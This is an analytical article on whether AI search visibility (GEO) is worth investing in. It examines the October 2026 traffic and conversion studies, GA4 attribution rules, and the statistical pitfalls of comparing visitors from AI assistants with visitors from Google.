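# Is AI search visibility worth investing in? The October 2026 studies and the evidence around them

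## What companies are buying and how the results are counted

AI search visibility is how often AI-written answers name a brand or link to its pages. These answers appear in AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. They also appear in Google Search, which shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above its ordinary results and has a conversational version called AI Mode. Someone who would once have typed "accounting software" into Google and worked down a page of links can now ask for a recommendation and get three names with reasons. Generative engine optimization (GEO), which some sellers call answer engine optimization (AEO), is work meant to get a company into those answers more often.

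GEO grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the older business of moving pages up Google's unpaid results, and much of the money for it comes from SEO budgets. Joe Levi, who runs the agency Noise Media Group, told Digiday that a client spending $10,000 a month on SEO would now expect at least half of that to cover GEO as well. The pet food brand Pawco instead raised its budget by 10% in one quarter to experiment. Matt Allfrey of the agency PMG recommends a pilot budget of one and a half to two times what a client already spends on search. He also concedes that the field lacks "a clear output or clear ROI" (return on investment).

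### What is on sale

The cheapest purchase is a tracking tool, which repeatedly asks several AI assistants a list of questions and records the brands and links in their answers. One supplier, Evertune, opened in 2024 and had more than 200 clients by March 2026, according to The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Its co-founder Brian Stempeck says his clients ask chatbots a million questions a month on average.

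The repetition is necessary because the answers vary. Seer Interactive's *AI Visibility is a Vanity Metric, here's how to tell your boss* describes the same prompt producing three results on one occasion and 17 on another, in no fixed order. A visibility score is therefore a sample average, such as "named in 30 of 100 runs", taken over questions that somebody chose. It doesn't show whether real customers ask those questions.

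Companies are also publishing more content. Athenahealth, a health care software company, found in late 2024 that chatbots lacked information about some of its products and left it out of their suggestions. It cleaned up old material on its website and social media channels, and over six months it published 250,000 words written for chatbots. Stacy Simpson, its chief marketing officer, told the New York Times that answers to relevant questions are now more likely to cite the company than a year before. The new text may well be the reason, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and the chatbots also changed during that year. Stempeck mentions a luxury fashion brand that went from publishing five pieces a month to around 100, and carmakers that put whole owner's manuals online.

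AI answers also draw on other people's websites, so companies pay for publicity there. Stacker, a start-up, distributes sponsored articles from brands such as DoorDash and Unilever to thousands of publishers. Its chief executive, Noah Greenberg, says in Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026) that more mentions on third-party sites raise a brand's visibility in AI answers. He has a commercial interest in this claim, as Stacker's annual recurring revenue grew from roughly $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million in March 2026. Purcell (2026), in *Marketing to the machines*, cites a Press Gazette report that Time and Axios now market their own prominence in AI answers to advertisers. Purcell, a publisher himself, regards most of the GEO industry as old snake oil in a new bottle. PPC Land summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into businesses that pay substantial sums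 to influence chatbots' recommendations, which can be manipulated because the systems read the web so shallowly.

Larger companies tend to buy all this as a package from an agency for a fixed monthly fee, called a retainer. Moraru (2026), in *GEO Services Cost*, puts agency work at $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month and tracking tools at $29 to more than $1,000. Moraru writes for Everything-PR, a trade site for the publicity business, so these figures come from the industry that charges the fees.

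### Mentions, links and clicks

Suppose an assistant recommends an accounting program. It may give only the name, or it may add a link to the maker's website or to a review on another site, in which case any click benefits the reviewer. The reader may also not click at all. Tracking tools record the mentions and links, while analytics software on the maker's website records only the people who arrive there.

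The search consultant Aleyda Solis treats citations and clicks as separate but partly overlapping, because AI answers cite many pages that get no visit as a result. A company's visibility can therefore rise while its traffic stays flat. A reader who sees a company mentioned but doesn't click may also remember the name and search for it on Google a week later. A search that contains the name of a company or product is called a branded search, and the visit that follows looks like any other visit from Google.

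### Three visits through Google Analytics 4

Most of the studies in this dispute rely on Google Analytics 4 (GA4), software that records visits to a website, which it calls sessions, and where they came from. A conversion is an action the site owner wants, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an enquiry (GA4 calls this a "key event"), and the conversion rate is conversions divided by sessions. Each owner decides which actions to count. In Search Engine Land's *Why every AI search study tells a different story*, Luca Tagliaferro says this is one reason published studies disagree about whether visitors from AI assistants convert better or worse than visitors from Google. He adds that most of the companies publishing these studies sell search tools or advice.

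GA4 tries to identify each session's source (the site the visitor came from) and medium (the type of route they took), then assigns the session to a channel using fixed rules. It relies mainly on the referrer, the address of the site where the visitor clicked a link, which browsers normally pass along.

Suppose first that a woman using ChatGPT in her browser clicks a link to the accounting company's website. The browser passes ChatGPT's address to the site. GA4 matches that address to its list of AI assistants, sets the medium to "ai-assistant" and assigns the session to its AI Assistant channel. This session is an AI referral, meaning one that analytics software can trace to a click in an AI assistant.

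Google (2026) announced the channel on 13 May. Before then, Search Engine Journal reported, GA4 put visits from AI assistants in the Referral channel along with clicks from blogs and news sites, and anyone who wanted to see them separately had to build a filter by hand. Anderson (2026), in *How to evaluate LLM traffic quality in GA4 (and act on it)*, describes the usual method, which is to ignore the channels and look for names such as chatgpt.com in the list of sources. A study with data from 2025 into the second half of 2026 includes visits from before and after the change, so its author has good reason to use the source names throughout. Since 11 June, GA4 has also had a field called Source Group, which combines the different labels for one platform under a single name. It covers ChatGPT and Perplexity and applies to past data. Google had not published its full list of recognised assistants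 when Search Engine Journal wrote about the channel.

If a man taps the same link in a phone app that passes no referrer, GA4 has nothing to match and files his session under Direct. The accounting company then can't tell that he came from an AI assistant rather than a bookmark. Links that people copy out of a chat and paste into a browser are also counted as Direct. Google's help page *Default channel group* describes Direct as visits through a saved link or a typed address, but the rule it gives is broader and covers sessions whose source is "(direct)" and whose medium is empty. Direct traffic is therefore traffic whose source the software doesn't know, as Greg Jarboe explains in Search Engine Journal's *When Direct Means We Don’t Know*.

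A third person searches on Google, reads the AI Overview and clicks a link inside it. This visit does have a recorded source, which is Google. Google's rules count clicks in AI Overviews and AI Mode as Organic Search and explicitly exclude them from the AI Assistant channel. Orbit Media's *AI Traffic Conversion Rates* points out that nobody can then separate them from clicks on the ordinary results. (For a time in 2025, a bug counted AI Mode visits as Direct instead, but Google has since fixed it.) In the studies that follow, "Google organic" means sessions from unpaid Google results, including these clicks. Anyone who uses GA4 to compare "AI" with "Google" is therefore comparing AI assistants with a total that includes clicks from Google's own AI answers.

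Visits prompted by a single AI answer can be counted in all three channels. A writer at Seer Interactive asked ChatGPT for a contractor and got 17 results, only some with links. Clicking a link counted as an AI visit, pasting a name into a search engine counted as an organic visit, and typing in an address counted as a direct visit.

GA4 attributes each session to the last click that led to it. For conversions, it uses a statistical model by default to divide credit among the channels through which the customer arrived. Both methods use only arrivals that GA4 recorded, so a recommendation that somebody read but did not click gets no credit.

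### The article of 22 October 2026

*New Studies Say AI Visibility & Search Not Worth Investing In* (Schwartz, 2026) collects three studies that came out within about a week. Barry Schwartz published it on Search Engine Roundtable, the search-industry news site he founded. The short article has a two-paragraph opening, links to the studies, a few quotations and charts, and a video in which the marketer Rand Fishkin sums up the findings.

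Marie Haynes (2026), in *GEO Is A Distraction*, found that Google sent far more visits than ChatGPT to a set of websites. SEO Works, a British agency, found a similar gap between Google and AI assistants as a group. Kevin Indig, who writes the newsletter Growth Memo, found no reliable relationship between AI search visibility and direct traffic or branded searches.

"Not worth investing in" is Schwartz's inference from these results, and he stated it with varying firmness. The studies "say" it in the page's title and "suggest" it in the headline above the text, while the opening sentence is that such spending "may not be worth it". His reason is that AI services send a tiny fraction of the traffic and conversions that Google sends. As he reports them, the studies count visits and conversions. None of them compares websites that spent money on GEO with websites that did not. Indig's study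 comes closest, because it examines whether visibility has effects beyond the click, but a well-known brand may be highly visible without spending anything on GEO.

Haynes partly agrees with Schwartz, but argues that attention should go to agentic search, in which AI systems carry out tasks for people, because she thinks the opportunity there is larger. Goodwin (2026), in *ChatGPT sends less than 1% of Google’s traffic*, accepts her point about scale but adds that current traffic does not settle how important AI search visibility may become. Forrester (2026), in *The Traffic Pool Is Shrinking, and Which Channel Fills It Matters Less*, calls all three studies careful and says that the industry's conclusion "traveled faster than the work itself". Forrester sells a tool that tracks brands in AI answers, and stands to lose if that conclusion holds.

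### What a return would consist of

A company deciding whether to pay for GEO needs to know the incremental return, the profit that would not have come without the spending:

**Incremental return = (extra conversions caused by the spending × profit per conversion) − cost**

A company can work out the cost from its invoices and staff time, and the profit per conversion from its accounts. GA4 reports conversions by channel, which is different from the number of extra conversions the spending caused. Fiorelli (2026) notes in *Dear SEOs, we must talk about marketing* that the channel credited with a sale may not be the one that caused it. He sells GEO services, but the point is an old one in marketing.

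The difference can turn an apparent gain into a loss. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for GEO and earns $250 on each conversion, so it needs 40 extra conversions a month to break even. GA4 shows 60 conversions from AI assistants, an apparent gain of $5,000. But if assistants already recommended the company and 35 of those 60 customers would have come anyway, the spending produced only 25 conversions and lost $3,750. If another 20 people also saw a recommendation that the spending had secured, didn't click, and later bought through a branded search, the spending produced 45 conversions and gained $1,250, though GA4 would still show 60 from AI assistants.

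A company also can't easily estimate the return in advance. In SEO, it can multiply the number of searches by the share of clicks a given position attracts, the conversion rate and the value of a customer. Seer Interactive's *27 GEO RFP questions you should be asking in 2026* calls the equivalent calculation for GEO impossible. Nobody knows how many people ask a given question, because almost every prompt is worded differently, and the share of readers who click shifts whenever an assistant's maker changes the layout of its answers. This is a fair objection to forecasting, but a company can still measure the effect afterwards if it has something to compare it with.

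Anderson recommends a small version of such a test, which involves changing one or two per cent of a site's pages, leaving similar pages alone as a control group, and comparing the two after 30 to 60 days. The untouched pages give some idea of what would have happened without the work, which a site-wide total cannot do. However, Anderson measures the outcome by GA4's count of visits from AI assistants, which would miss customers who tap a link in an app that passes no referrer, or who remember the name and search for it later.

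## Marie Haynes: traffic from ChatGPT and Google on 100 websites

Haynes, a search consultant, published her article on 21 October 2026, a day before Schwartz linked to it. She used 12 months of GA4 data from 100 websites of varying sizes, covering more than 145 million sessions, to compare visits from AI assistants with visits from Google organic search.

ChatGPT sent 0.62% as many sessions as Google organic search, or one for every 161 from Google. All AI assistants together sent 0.73% as many, or one for every 137. As Goodwin points out, these are ratios to Google organic traffic, not shares of a website's total traffic. They also aren't shares of referral traffic, which is clicks from other websites. If a website gets half its visits from Google organic search, a ratio of 0.62% means ChatGPT sends 0.31% of all its visits.

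ChatGPT also sent little traffic in absolute terms. Even if Google had sent nearly all of the 145 million sessions, ChatGPT would have sent about 900,000 in the year, or roughly 25 a day to the average website.

Only 55 of the 100 websites tracked conversions. On those, 13.8% of visitors from ChatGPT converted, about 4.6 times the 3.02% rate for visitors from Google's organic search results. Google still brought 27 times as many conversions as all AI assistants combined, because it sent many more visitors.

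### The figures at the scale of one website

It helps to apply these ratios to 100,000 sessions from Google organic, a little less than the study's average of about 120,000 a month per website.

| Source | Sessions | Conversion rate | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google organic | 100,000 | 3.02% | 3,020 |
| ChatGPT | 620 | 13.8% | about 86 |
| All AI assistants | 730 | about 15% (implied) | about 112 (3,020 ÷ 27) |

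The last row doesn't fit the others very well. It leaves 110 sessions and 26 conversions for the assistants other than ChatGPT, a conversion rate of about 24%. Those visitors may really have converted at that rate, but the mismatch may also come from combining two sets of websites. The traffic ratios come from all 100 websites, while the conversion rates and the 27-fold gap come from the 55 that tracked conversions. If AI assistants sent those 55 websites 0.81% as many visits as Google, rather than 0.73%, a conversion rate of 13.8% for every assistant would produce the 27-fold gap. The example is useful for orders of magnitude, but not for forecasting a particular month.

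Schwartz quotes Haynes as writing that Google drove "96.5% of the total conversions across all channels analyzed". The "channels analyzed" must be Google organic and AI assistants only, so the figure restates the 27-fold gap between them and does not measure Google's share of all these companies' business. If Google brings 27 conversions for every one from AI assistants, its share of the two together is 27/28, or 96.4%, and rounding accounts for the difference (a gap of 27.3 gives 96.5%). AI assistants take up the remaining 3.5%, which leaves nothing for advertisements, email, social media or direct traffic.

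### What totals from many websites can hide

Haynes gives the 0.62% as a figure for the whole dataset, which suggests that she added up the sessions from all 100 websites before dividing. This method, called pooling, gives every session equal weight, so a website with 10 million sessions counts for 100 times as much as one with 100,000.

Suppose a large news site gets 10 million visits from Google and 20,000 from ChatGPT, a ratio of 0.2%. Nine small software companies each get 100,000 visits from Google and 2,000 from ChatGPT, a ratio of 2%. The pooled ratio for all ten sites is 0.35%, but nine of them have a ratio almost six times as high. The owner of a small website would learn more from the median of the 100 separate ratios than from the pooled figure.

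Pooling can also create a difference in conversion rates where none exists. For example, 20% of a design tool's visitors might sign up for a free trial and 1% of a magazine's visitors might subscribe, wherever they come from. Google sends 10,000 visits to the design tool and 90,000 to the magazine, which makes 2,900 conversions from 100,000 visits, a rate of 2.9%. ChatGPT sends 420 visits to the design tool and 200 to the magazine, which makes 86 conversions from 620 visits, a rate of 13.9%. These rates nearly match the ones Haynes found, but they differ only because ChatGPT sends a larger share of its visitors to the design tool.

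The real gap probably has more than one cause. Seer Interactive's *Study: The AI Search Landscape*, which uses data from the agency's clients in 2025, also found that visitors from every AI assistant it examined converted better than visitors from organic search, but the size of the advantage was very different. Visits from Perplexity converted at 15.9% and those from organic search at 9.77%, a ratio of 1.6. The organic search rate was more than three times the rate in Haynes's data. It is more likely that the two groups of companies sell different things and count different actions as conversions than that search visitors to Seer's clients were three times as eager.

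Goodwin notes that Haynes did not specify the industries or how the websites defined a conversion. Both affect how well her averages apply to a particular company. Among Seer Interactive's clients, business services firms got more than 1% of their sessions from AI, and some inner pages of health care sites converted more than 30% of visitors from AI. If a business services firm got half its traffic from Google, its ratio on Haynes's measure would be above 2%, about three times her figure for all assistants.

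The choice of websites may also matter. GA4 data are private, so the sample presumably consists of websites whose owners gave Haynes access. Owners who turn to a search consultant may depend on Google more than most companies do, which would lower the ratio.

GA4 also fails to recognise some visits from AI assistants. Blauer (2026), in *GA4's AI Assistant Channel Undercounts Your AI Traffic*, warns that GA4 splits ChatGPT visits across three channels, so its AI Assistant channel undercounts them. Haynes reports ChatGPT separately, so she most likely identified its visits by source name. That method avoids the problem but still misses sessions with no recorded source.

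Her result would hold even if GA4 had missed many visits from AI assistants. If it had recognised only half of them, the true ratio would be 1.46% and Google would still bring 13 or 14 times as many conversions. Assistants would match Google only if GA4 had missed 26 of their conversions for every one it recorded. Her conclusion about scale is much more reliable than the 4.6-fold difference in conversion rates, which depends on which websites she included and what those sites counted as a conversion.

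### ChatGPT referrals after August 2025

Some of the case for GEO depends on AI traffic continuing to grow. Seer Interactive found that AI referrals to its clients were 113% higher in May to July 2025 than in the previous three months. If a channel with 0.62% of Google's traffic kept growing at that pace, it would overtake Google in about 20 months, and it might make sense for a company to pay for a good position early.

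On the websites in Haynes's study, ChatGPT referrals stopped growing exponentially in August 2025 and then declined, according to Goodwin's account. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic* reports a drop at about the same time, found by Josh Blyskal of Profound, which tracks brands in AI answers. In a dataset of more than a million visits from ChatGPT, he found that referrals had fallen by 52% since 21 July 2025. Blyskal thought that ChatGPT had begun to favour websites that provide "answers" and was citing fewer minor ones. Several people who manage large websites replied that they saw no decline, which would make sense if the decline mainly affected smaller sites.

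Other series show growth over the same period. Digiday published figures from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb in which ChatGPT referrals were 52% higher in September to November 2025 than a year earlier. This doesn't necessarily conflict with a fall after July, because traffic that triples in the year to July and then halves is still 50% above its starting point.

ChatGPT's referrals to websites fell in August 2025 while its use was still growing, as Search Engine Roundtable pointed out, so the fall doesn't mean that fewer people were reading its recommendations.

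Haynes's main comparison covers 12 months, but Goodwin says that she gave no exact reporting dates. If the 12 months ended when she published, they would have started in October 2025, too late to show any growth before the peak in August 2025. Either they ended well before publication, or she used a longer series to study growth. If the 12 months include the August peak, the ratio at the time of publication may have been lower than 0.62%. It could equally have been higher if Google organic traffic to these websites was falling, which the study did not measure.

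### Why Haynes calls GEO a distraction

Calling GEO a distraction implies that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere, and the traffic figures are the main support for that claim. In the passage Goodwin quotes, Haynes says the AI search actually sending people to businesses today "isn’t ChatGPT. It’s Google." Fiorelli disputes her conclusion but accepts much of her reasoning. He shares her scepticism about GEO platforms whose metrics have uncertain business value, and he thinks abandoning established SEO work to pursue ChatGPT citations would be extremely questionable.

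Her remark about Google goes slightly beyond her data. Google organic traffic includes clicks in AI Overviews, so the study can't show how many of those visits came from Google's AI answers. It supports paying attention to Google as a whole, but it is little help in judging GEO work aimed at those answers, because any visits from that work would be counted as Google traffic.

Haynes also writes about product quality and user satisfaction, but she wants businesses to pursue the opportunity in agentic search. Her earlier post, *Why Google's New Google Agent Is the Biggest Mindset Shift in SEO History*, gives some idea of what this would involve. In it, she urges businesses to understand several protocols, shared technical rules that let AI agents deal with other computer systems.

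Suppose someone asks an agent to order printer ink. The Model Context Protocol would let the agent check stock in a shop's database. Agent2Agent would let it negotiate with the shop's agent, and the Universal Commerce Protocol would let it buy the ink directly from a search results page. For shops that still want the agent to use their website, WebMCP would let it do so natively, which should be faster than how standard browser agents work now.

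The woman might buy without ever visiting the shop's website, so GA4 could show a fall in traffic during a very successful year of agentic sales. This complicates the comparison between GEO and agentic search. Haynes judges GEO by the visits and conversions it brings today, and agentic search by what it may bring later. To show that agentic search is the better investment, she would need to measure both the same way, for instance by the extra profit from spending $10,000 on each.

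The two kinds of work may also overlap, because an agent has to choose a shop before it can buy ink. If it chooses roughly as an assistant picks names to recommend, work that gets a shop recommended would also help the shop win agentic sales. If the agent mostly compares price, stock and delivery time through the protocols, articles written for chatbots would matter much less. Evidence that agents choose in this second way would strengthen Haynes's case.

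The argument for putting the money into ordinary SEO has a similar gap. Google's 27-fold lead is in the conversions companies already have, and it doesn't show how many more they would gain by spending more. In the example of 100,000 Google sessions, a 1% improvement in Google conversions brings 30 extra conversions, and GEO would have to raise conversions from AI assistants by 27% to match it. That is a demanding target, and SEO is probably the better buy for a company with obvious faults on its website. But another 1% may be very expensive for a company that has spent ten years improving its position on Google, while one that chatbots have never mentioned could perhaps double its few AI conversions cheaply. The study doesn't report what either improvement would cost.

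### Taylor's reply

Search Engine Journal, which had republished Haynes's article, ran a reply on 5 November, *GEO Isn't A Distraction* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor argues that AI answers shape buying decisions before anyone clicks, so referral data miss much of their value. He also says visitors from ChatGPT convert at nearly five times the rate of visitors from search.

The conversion rate adds less to his case than it seems to, because it matches the 4.6-fold difference in Haynes's data, which her 27-fold gap in conversions already includes. It fits Taylor's account of how people decide. People who have spent ten minutes using ChatGPT to compare accounting programs may reach a maker's website almost ready to buy, and so would convert at a high rate. But the rate would be just as high if people had chosen a program beforehand and used ChatGPT only to find the link, or if ChatGPT sent most of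 its visitors to websites with easy conversions.

Fiorelli bases a fuller version of this argument on advertising research. Les Binet and Peter Field distinguish sales activation, which reaches people who are close to buying, from brand building, which makes people more likely to think of a brand when they need something later. Sales activation tends to produce quick, traceable results. Brand building works through memory and takes longer, so a company that looks only at traceable sales will spend too little on it. Across the campaigns they studied, Binet and Field found that the best balance was about 60% brand building to 40% activation, with large differences between industries. Fiorelli argues that referrals and conversions measure activation, while a mention in an AI answer may work more like brand building. He does not recommend the 60/40 split for SEO budgets.

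He gives the example of a man who has just taken up running and asks an assistant which shoes suit a beginner. It names three brands, and the man closes the app. A month later, he sees one of the three in a shop, recognises the name and buys a pair, but the brand's GA4 account shows no session from him.

Such sales surely happen, but it is much harder to say how often. An advertiser repeats a brand's name and imagery to the same people for months, whereas an assistant may mention the brand once, next to two competitors, and name different brands to someone else. Findings about advertising campaigns may therefore not apply to a single mention in a list. The seller of almost any marketing service with poor measurable results could make the same argument, so it can't justify a budget without some evidence of the effect.

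Evidence for Taylor's view would have to show that people who see a brand in an AI answer later buy from it more often than similar people who don't. The two groups must be similar because someone who asks an assistant about running shoes is already more likely than average to buy some. Kevin Indig and Similarweb have looked for signs of this influence in website traffic and in individual people's browsing. A company would also need to know that its GEO spending had produced the mentions.

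The influence can be worth far less than Google's traffic and still cover its cost. The company in the earlier example needed 40 extra conversions a month to pay for a $10,000 retainer. By Haynes's ratios, a website with a million Google sessions a month would get about 1,120 conversions a month from AI assistants, so GEO would have to add less than 4%. A website with 100,000 Google sessions would get about 112, and GEO would have to add 36%. With 10,000 sessions, it would get about 11, and its owner would need to believe that the retainer could add more than three times that number, mostly from people who never click.

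## SEO Works: do visitors from AI assistants convert better?

Haynes and Taylor disagree about GEO, but both accept that visitors from ChatGPT convert four to five times as often as visitors from search. The second study in Schwartz's article points to a much smaller advantage. This benchmark by the agency SEO Works is called *How Much Traffic Do AI Assistants Actually Send, And Does It Convert Better?* According to Schwartz, organic search brought 39 times as much traffic as AI assistants, and AI referrals brought 3.2 conversions for every 100 from organic search. AI referrals converted at 0.67 times the rate of paid search (clicks on ads in search results) and 2.48 times the rate of direct traffic.

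Schwartz doesn't give the number of websites, the period or the definition of a conversion, so it's hard to tell which companies the benchmark describes. The websites may well belong to SEO Works' clients. According to The SEO Works' *EntityMap* (2026), the agency's machine-readable description of itself, it has more than 80 specialists and sells SEO, paid search and GEO. The agency earns money from both sides of the comparison, so it has less reason than a pure GEO agency to favour one.

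The same file advertises a campaign for the delivery company DHL in which referrals from ChatGPT grew by 121% in a quarter. This is consistent with the benchmark, because AI referrals can more than double and still be a small share of traffic. At that growth rate, a company that started with one AI visit for every 39 from search would end the quarter with one for every 18, if its search visits stayed flat.

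### Working out the advantage over organic search

Schwartz quotes no direct comparison between the conversion rates of AI assistants and organic search, but it follows from the other figures. AI assistants sent 1/39 as many visits as organic search, or 2.56%, and brought 3.2% as many conversions:

**3.2% ÷ 2.56% = 1.25**

Visitors from AI assistants were therefore about 25% more likely to convert than visitors from organic search. Because the published figures are rounded, the advantage could be anywhere from 21% to 28%. This assumes that SEO Works added up the visits and conversions from one set of websites. If it used the median website for each figure instead, 25% is only a rough estimate, because the median website for traffic may not be the median for conversions.

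On the same assumption, if 2% of visitors from organic search converted, the rates would be 2.5% for AI assistants, 3.7% for paid search and 1% for direct traffic. This order isn't surprising, because advertisers tend to pay for the searches people make when they are about to buy. Direct traffic includes many existing customers who are there to log in and have no reason to sign up again.

Visitors from AI assistants can seem to convert well or badly, depending on which traffic they are compared with. *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (Southern, 2026) compares retailers' visits from AI with all their other traffic, not with search alone. *ChatGPT Traffic Out-Converts Paid Social. Read Two Numbers, Not One* (Hex-ko, 2026) reports that in 973 online shops, visitors from ChatGPT converted better than those from paid social media but worse than those from organic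 search.

### Nearly the same number of conversions as Haynes found

| | AI visits per 100 from search | AI conversion rate ÷ search conversion rate | AI conversions per 100 from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO Works | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| Haynes, all assistants | 0.73 | about 5.1 (implied) | 3.7 |

The last column is the product of the other two. SEO Works found 3.5 times as much AI traffic relative to search as Haynes did, but she found a conversion advantage about four times as large, so the differences almost cancel out.

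This could be a coincidence, or it could come from the kinds of pages on the websites. Suppose a software company gets 10,000 visits from Google to its product pages and makes 300 sales from them. It also gets 250 visits from AI assistants and makes 10 sales from those. That is 2.5 AI visits for every 100 from Google, and the AI visitors convert 1.33 times as well, which is close to SEO Works' result. The company then starts a blog that brings in another 25,000 visits from Google but no sales. It now gets 0.71 AI visits for every 100 from Google, and its AI visitors convert 4.7 times as well, which is close to Haynes's result. Both before and after the blog, AI assistants bring 3.3 sales for every 100 from Google.

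Nobody has shown that Haynes's websites have more articles than SEO Works'. But the example shows why conversions per 100 from search is a better figure for comparing studies than the conversion rate. Blog readers who never buy don't change the first figure, which is also closer to what a company is paying for.

The two studies also use different denominators. SEO Works compared AI assistants with all organic search, including Bing and other search engines, while Haynes compared them with Google alone. If the other search engines brought a tenth as many conversions as Google, her 3.7 would fall to about 3.4 on SEO Works' measure.

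Two more studies found similar results. On the 97 business-to-business (B2B) websites that Orbit Media examined, 2.1% of visitors from ChatGPT became leads (potential customers who get in touch), compared with 0.5% of visitors from Google. But Google sent 100 times as many people, so ChatGPT brought about four leads for every 100 from Google. Goodwin reports in *LLM traffic converts about the same as organic search* that the marketing agency Amsive studied 54 websites, where less than 1% of sessions came from AI assistants and about 32% came from organic search. The conversion rate was 4.87% for AI assistants and 4.6% for search, so AI assistants brought at most 3.3 conversions for every 100 from search.

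The difference in traffic may partly come from the mix of industries. Aleyda Solis found that across 40 websites, AI traffic ranged from 0.48% of organic search traffic in real estate to 2.08% in finance. SEO Works' 2.56% is above the finance figure, so industry may not explain all of the difference. Companies that hire an agency with a GEO service may already get more AI traffic than most.

### Which pages visitors land on

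The largest conversion advantage in this debate comes from one company, Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. During 30 days in 2025, AI assistants brought 0.5% of its visits and 12.1% of its sign-ups. Stox's *Does AI Search Traffic Convert Better Than Traditional Search?* reports that these visitors converted at 23 times the rate of those from organic search. Even if all the other sign-ups had come from organic search, AI assistants would have brought about 14 for every 100 from search, roughly four times the figure in the larger studies. In a later post, Ahrefs still described AI as its best-converting channel, with a rate above 10%.

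About 80% of these AI visitors went to the homepage, the free tools or the product pages. Ahrefs also has a popular blog, and someone who finds an article through Google may only want to read it. If blog readers never signed up, and visitors from AI and from search signed up at the same rate on the other pages, a 23-fold gap would mean that only 3.5% of search visitors landed on those other pages. That seems too low for a company whose free tools and name also attract searches, so the AI visitors were probably also keener to sign up.

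Other websites show a similar tendency. *What 600,000 AI Sessions Reveal About the Content That Wins AI Traffic* (Carter and Berry, 2026) found that 31% of nearly 600,000 AI sessions went to homepages. More than 90% went to pages meant for people comparing options or ready to decide.

A fairer test would compare visitors from AI and from Google who land on the same page. Orbit Media sorted its landing pages by type and found that AI visitors converted at high rates on every type, including blog articles, which received the most AI visits. But it did not publish the same rates for Google visitors, so its published figures can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the source.

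Orbit Media suggests, as Taylor does, that people compare companies in the assistant and click when they are nearly ready to buy. It adds that some already know the company and only want its website, so more visibility would add little in those cases. A visit to the homepage fits both explanations. People also use Google to find companies they already know, so these visits give AI a conversion advantage only if they make up a larger share of AI visits than of Google visits.

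Stox doubts that Ahrefs' visitors from AI assistants would keep converting at such a high rate if assistants replaced search. He estimates that people using assistants click links 75% less often than people using search. If everyone switched and the new visitors still converted 23 times as well, Ahrefs would get a quarter of the visitors it now gets from search but more than five times the conversions. He thinks that is too good to be true, and he is probably right. A change in how people search wouldn't create five times as many people who need SEO software.

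### What counts as a conversion

Orbit Media found that the conversions recorded on its 97 websites included scrolling, watching videos and applying for jobs, because owners had set up GA4 to count them. It removed these by hand, then separated contact forms, demo requests and phone calls from lesser actions such as newsletter subscriptions and downloads. The threefold advantage it reports for AI visitors is for the first group, over a year to June 2026.

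Siege Media, an agency that sells GEO, found a much lower figure across 78 websites between January and May 2026. AI visitors converted at a median of 1.26 times the rate of organic search visitors. By industry, the median ranged from 1.01 in online retail to 1.67 in financial services, with business software at 1.05. Siege Media used GA4's session key event rate, which is the share of sessions with at least one conversion, as defined by each site's owner.

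A loose definition of conversion can hide a real advantage. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 search visitors and 15 of every 1,000 AI visitors fill in a contact form, and another 300 in each group scroll to the bottom of the page. AI visitors are three times as likely to fill in the form, but if the site owner also counts scrolling, the totals are 305 and 315 and the advantage almost disappears. This may be one reason Siege Media found so little difference among business software companies when Orbit Media found so much on B2B sites. However, Siege Media required "standard key-event tracking", which may have removed the worst cases.

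The definition of a conversion can't explain everything. Amsive counted only purchases and completed forms and still found rates of 4.87% and 4.6%, so a strict definition doesn't guarantee a large advantage.

Even within one set of websites, the size of the AI advantage can depend on which action is counted. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* covers more than 1,200 publishers. AI visitors signed up at 11 times the rate of search visitors (1.66% against 0.15%), but subscribed at only 2.4 times the rate (1.34% against 0.55%). On Orbit Media's websites, AI visitors had a threefold advantage for serious enquiries and a twofold one for newsletters and downloads. A company therefore can't use a single "AI conversion advantage" in its budget, and differences between industries add further variation.

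### Small numbers of conversions

Amsive tested the difference between 4.87% and 4.6% and found that it was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. If a website gets 1,000 visitors from AI assistants and each has a 4.6% chance of converting, it should expect 46 conversions, but random variation would usually put the number anywhere between 33 and 59, a rate of 3.3% to 5.9%. The website would need about 48,000 AI visitors to have a good chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one Amsive measured. AI visitors may therefore convert slightly better on these websites, but an average advantage of four or five times is much harder to reconcile with the data, especially as Amsive found no reliable lift on the busier sites either.

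Orbit Media included websites with as few as 100 AI sessions in the year. If 2% of AI visitors become leads, about one in eight websites with 100 sessions would record no leads from AI by chance alone. Orbit Media found its pattern on only about two thirds of individual websites, and some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

Siege Media set a higher minimum of 250 AI sessions and 1,000 organic sessions, but it also excluded websites where either source produced no conversions. Because AI sends so few visitors, this exclusion is more likely to remove websites where AI did badly than those where search did. If it removed ten websites with no AI conversions, putting them back would move the median five places down the ranking. The true median is therefore probably a little below 1.26.

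For one client of Seer Interactive, ChatGPT visitors converted at 15.9% and Google organic visitors at 1.76% between October 2024 and April 2025. The client had almost 11,000 AI sessions, so luck is unlikely to explain the ninefold gap, but one company's results give others no particular reason to expect the same. Google sent the client almost 14 million sessions, so AI assistants still brought it at most about 0.7 conversions for every 100 from Google. That ratio was much higher in SEO Works' benchmark, even though the AI visitors' advantage in conversion rate was only 1.25-fold.

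### Averages and medians

Orbit Media found that AI visitors had a threefold advantage when it pooled the websites' data and a sevenfold advantage when it used the median website, so their advantage was probably smaller on the large websites. It isn't clear whether Orbit Media took the median of 97 separate ratios or divided the median AI conversion rate by the median search conversion rate, and the two methods can give quite different answers.

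Siege Media also used a median, so its disagreement with Orbit Media is wider than it appears from the headline figures, at 1.26 against 7. Siege Media calls the sevenfold advantage a myth and rarely found ratios above three, but such ratios seem to have been common on Orbit Media's websites. The B2B sites, the hand-sorted leads and the lower minimum for AI sessions may all have contributed to the difference, but the published results don't show how much each one mattered.

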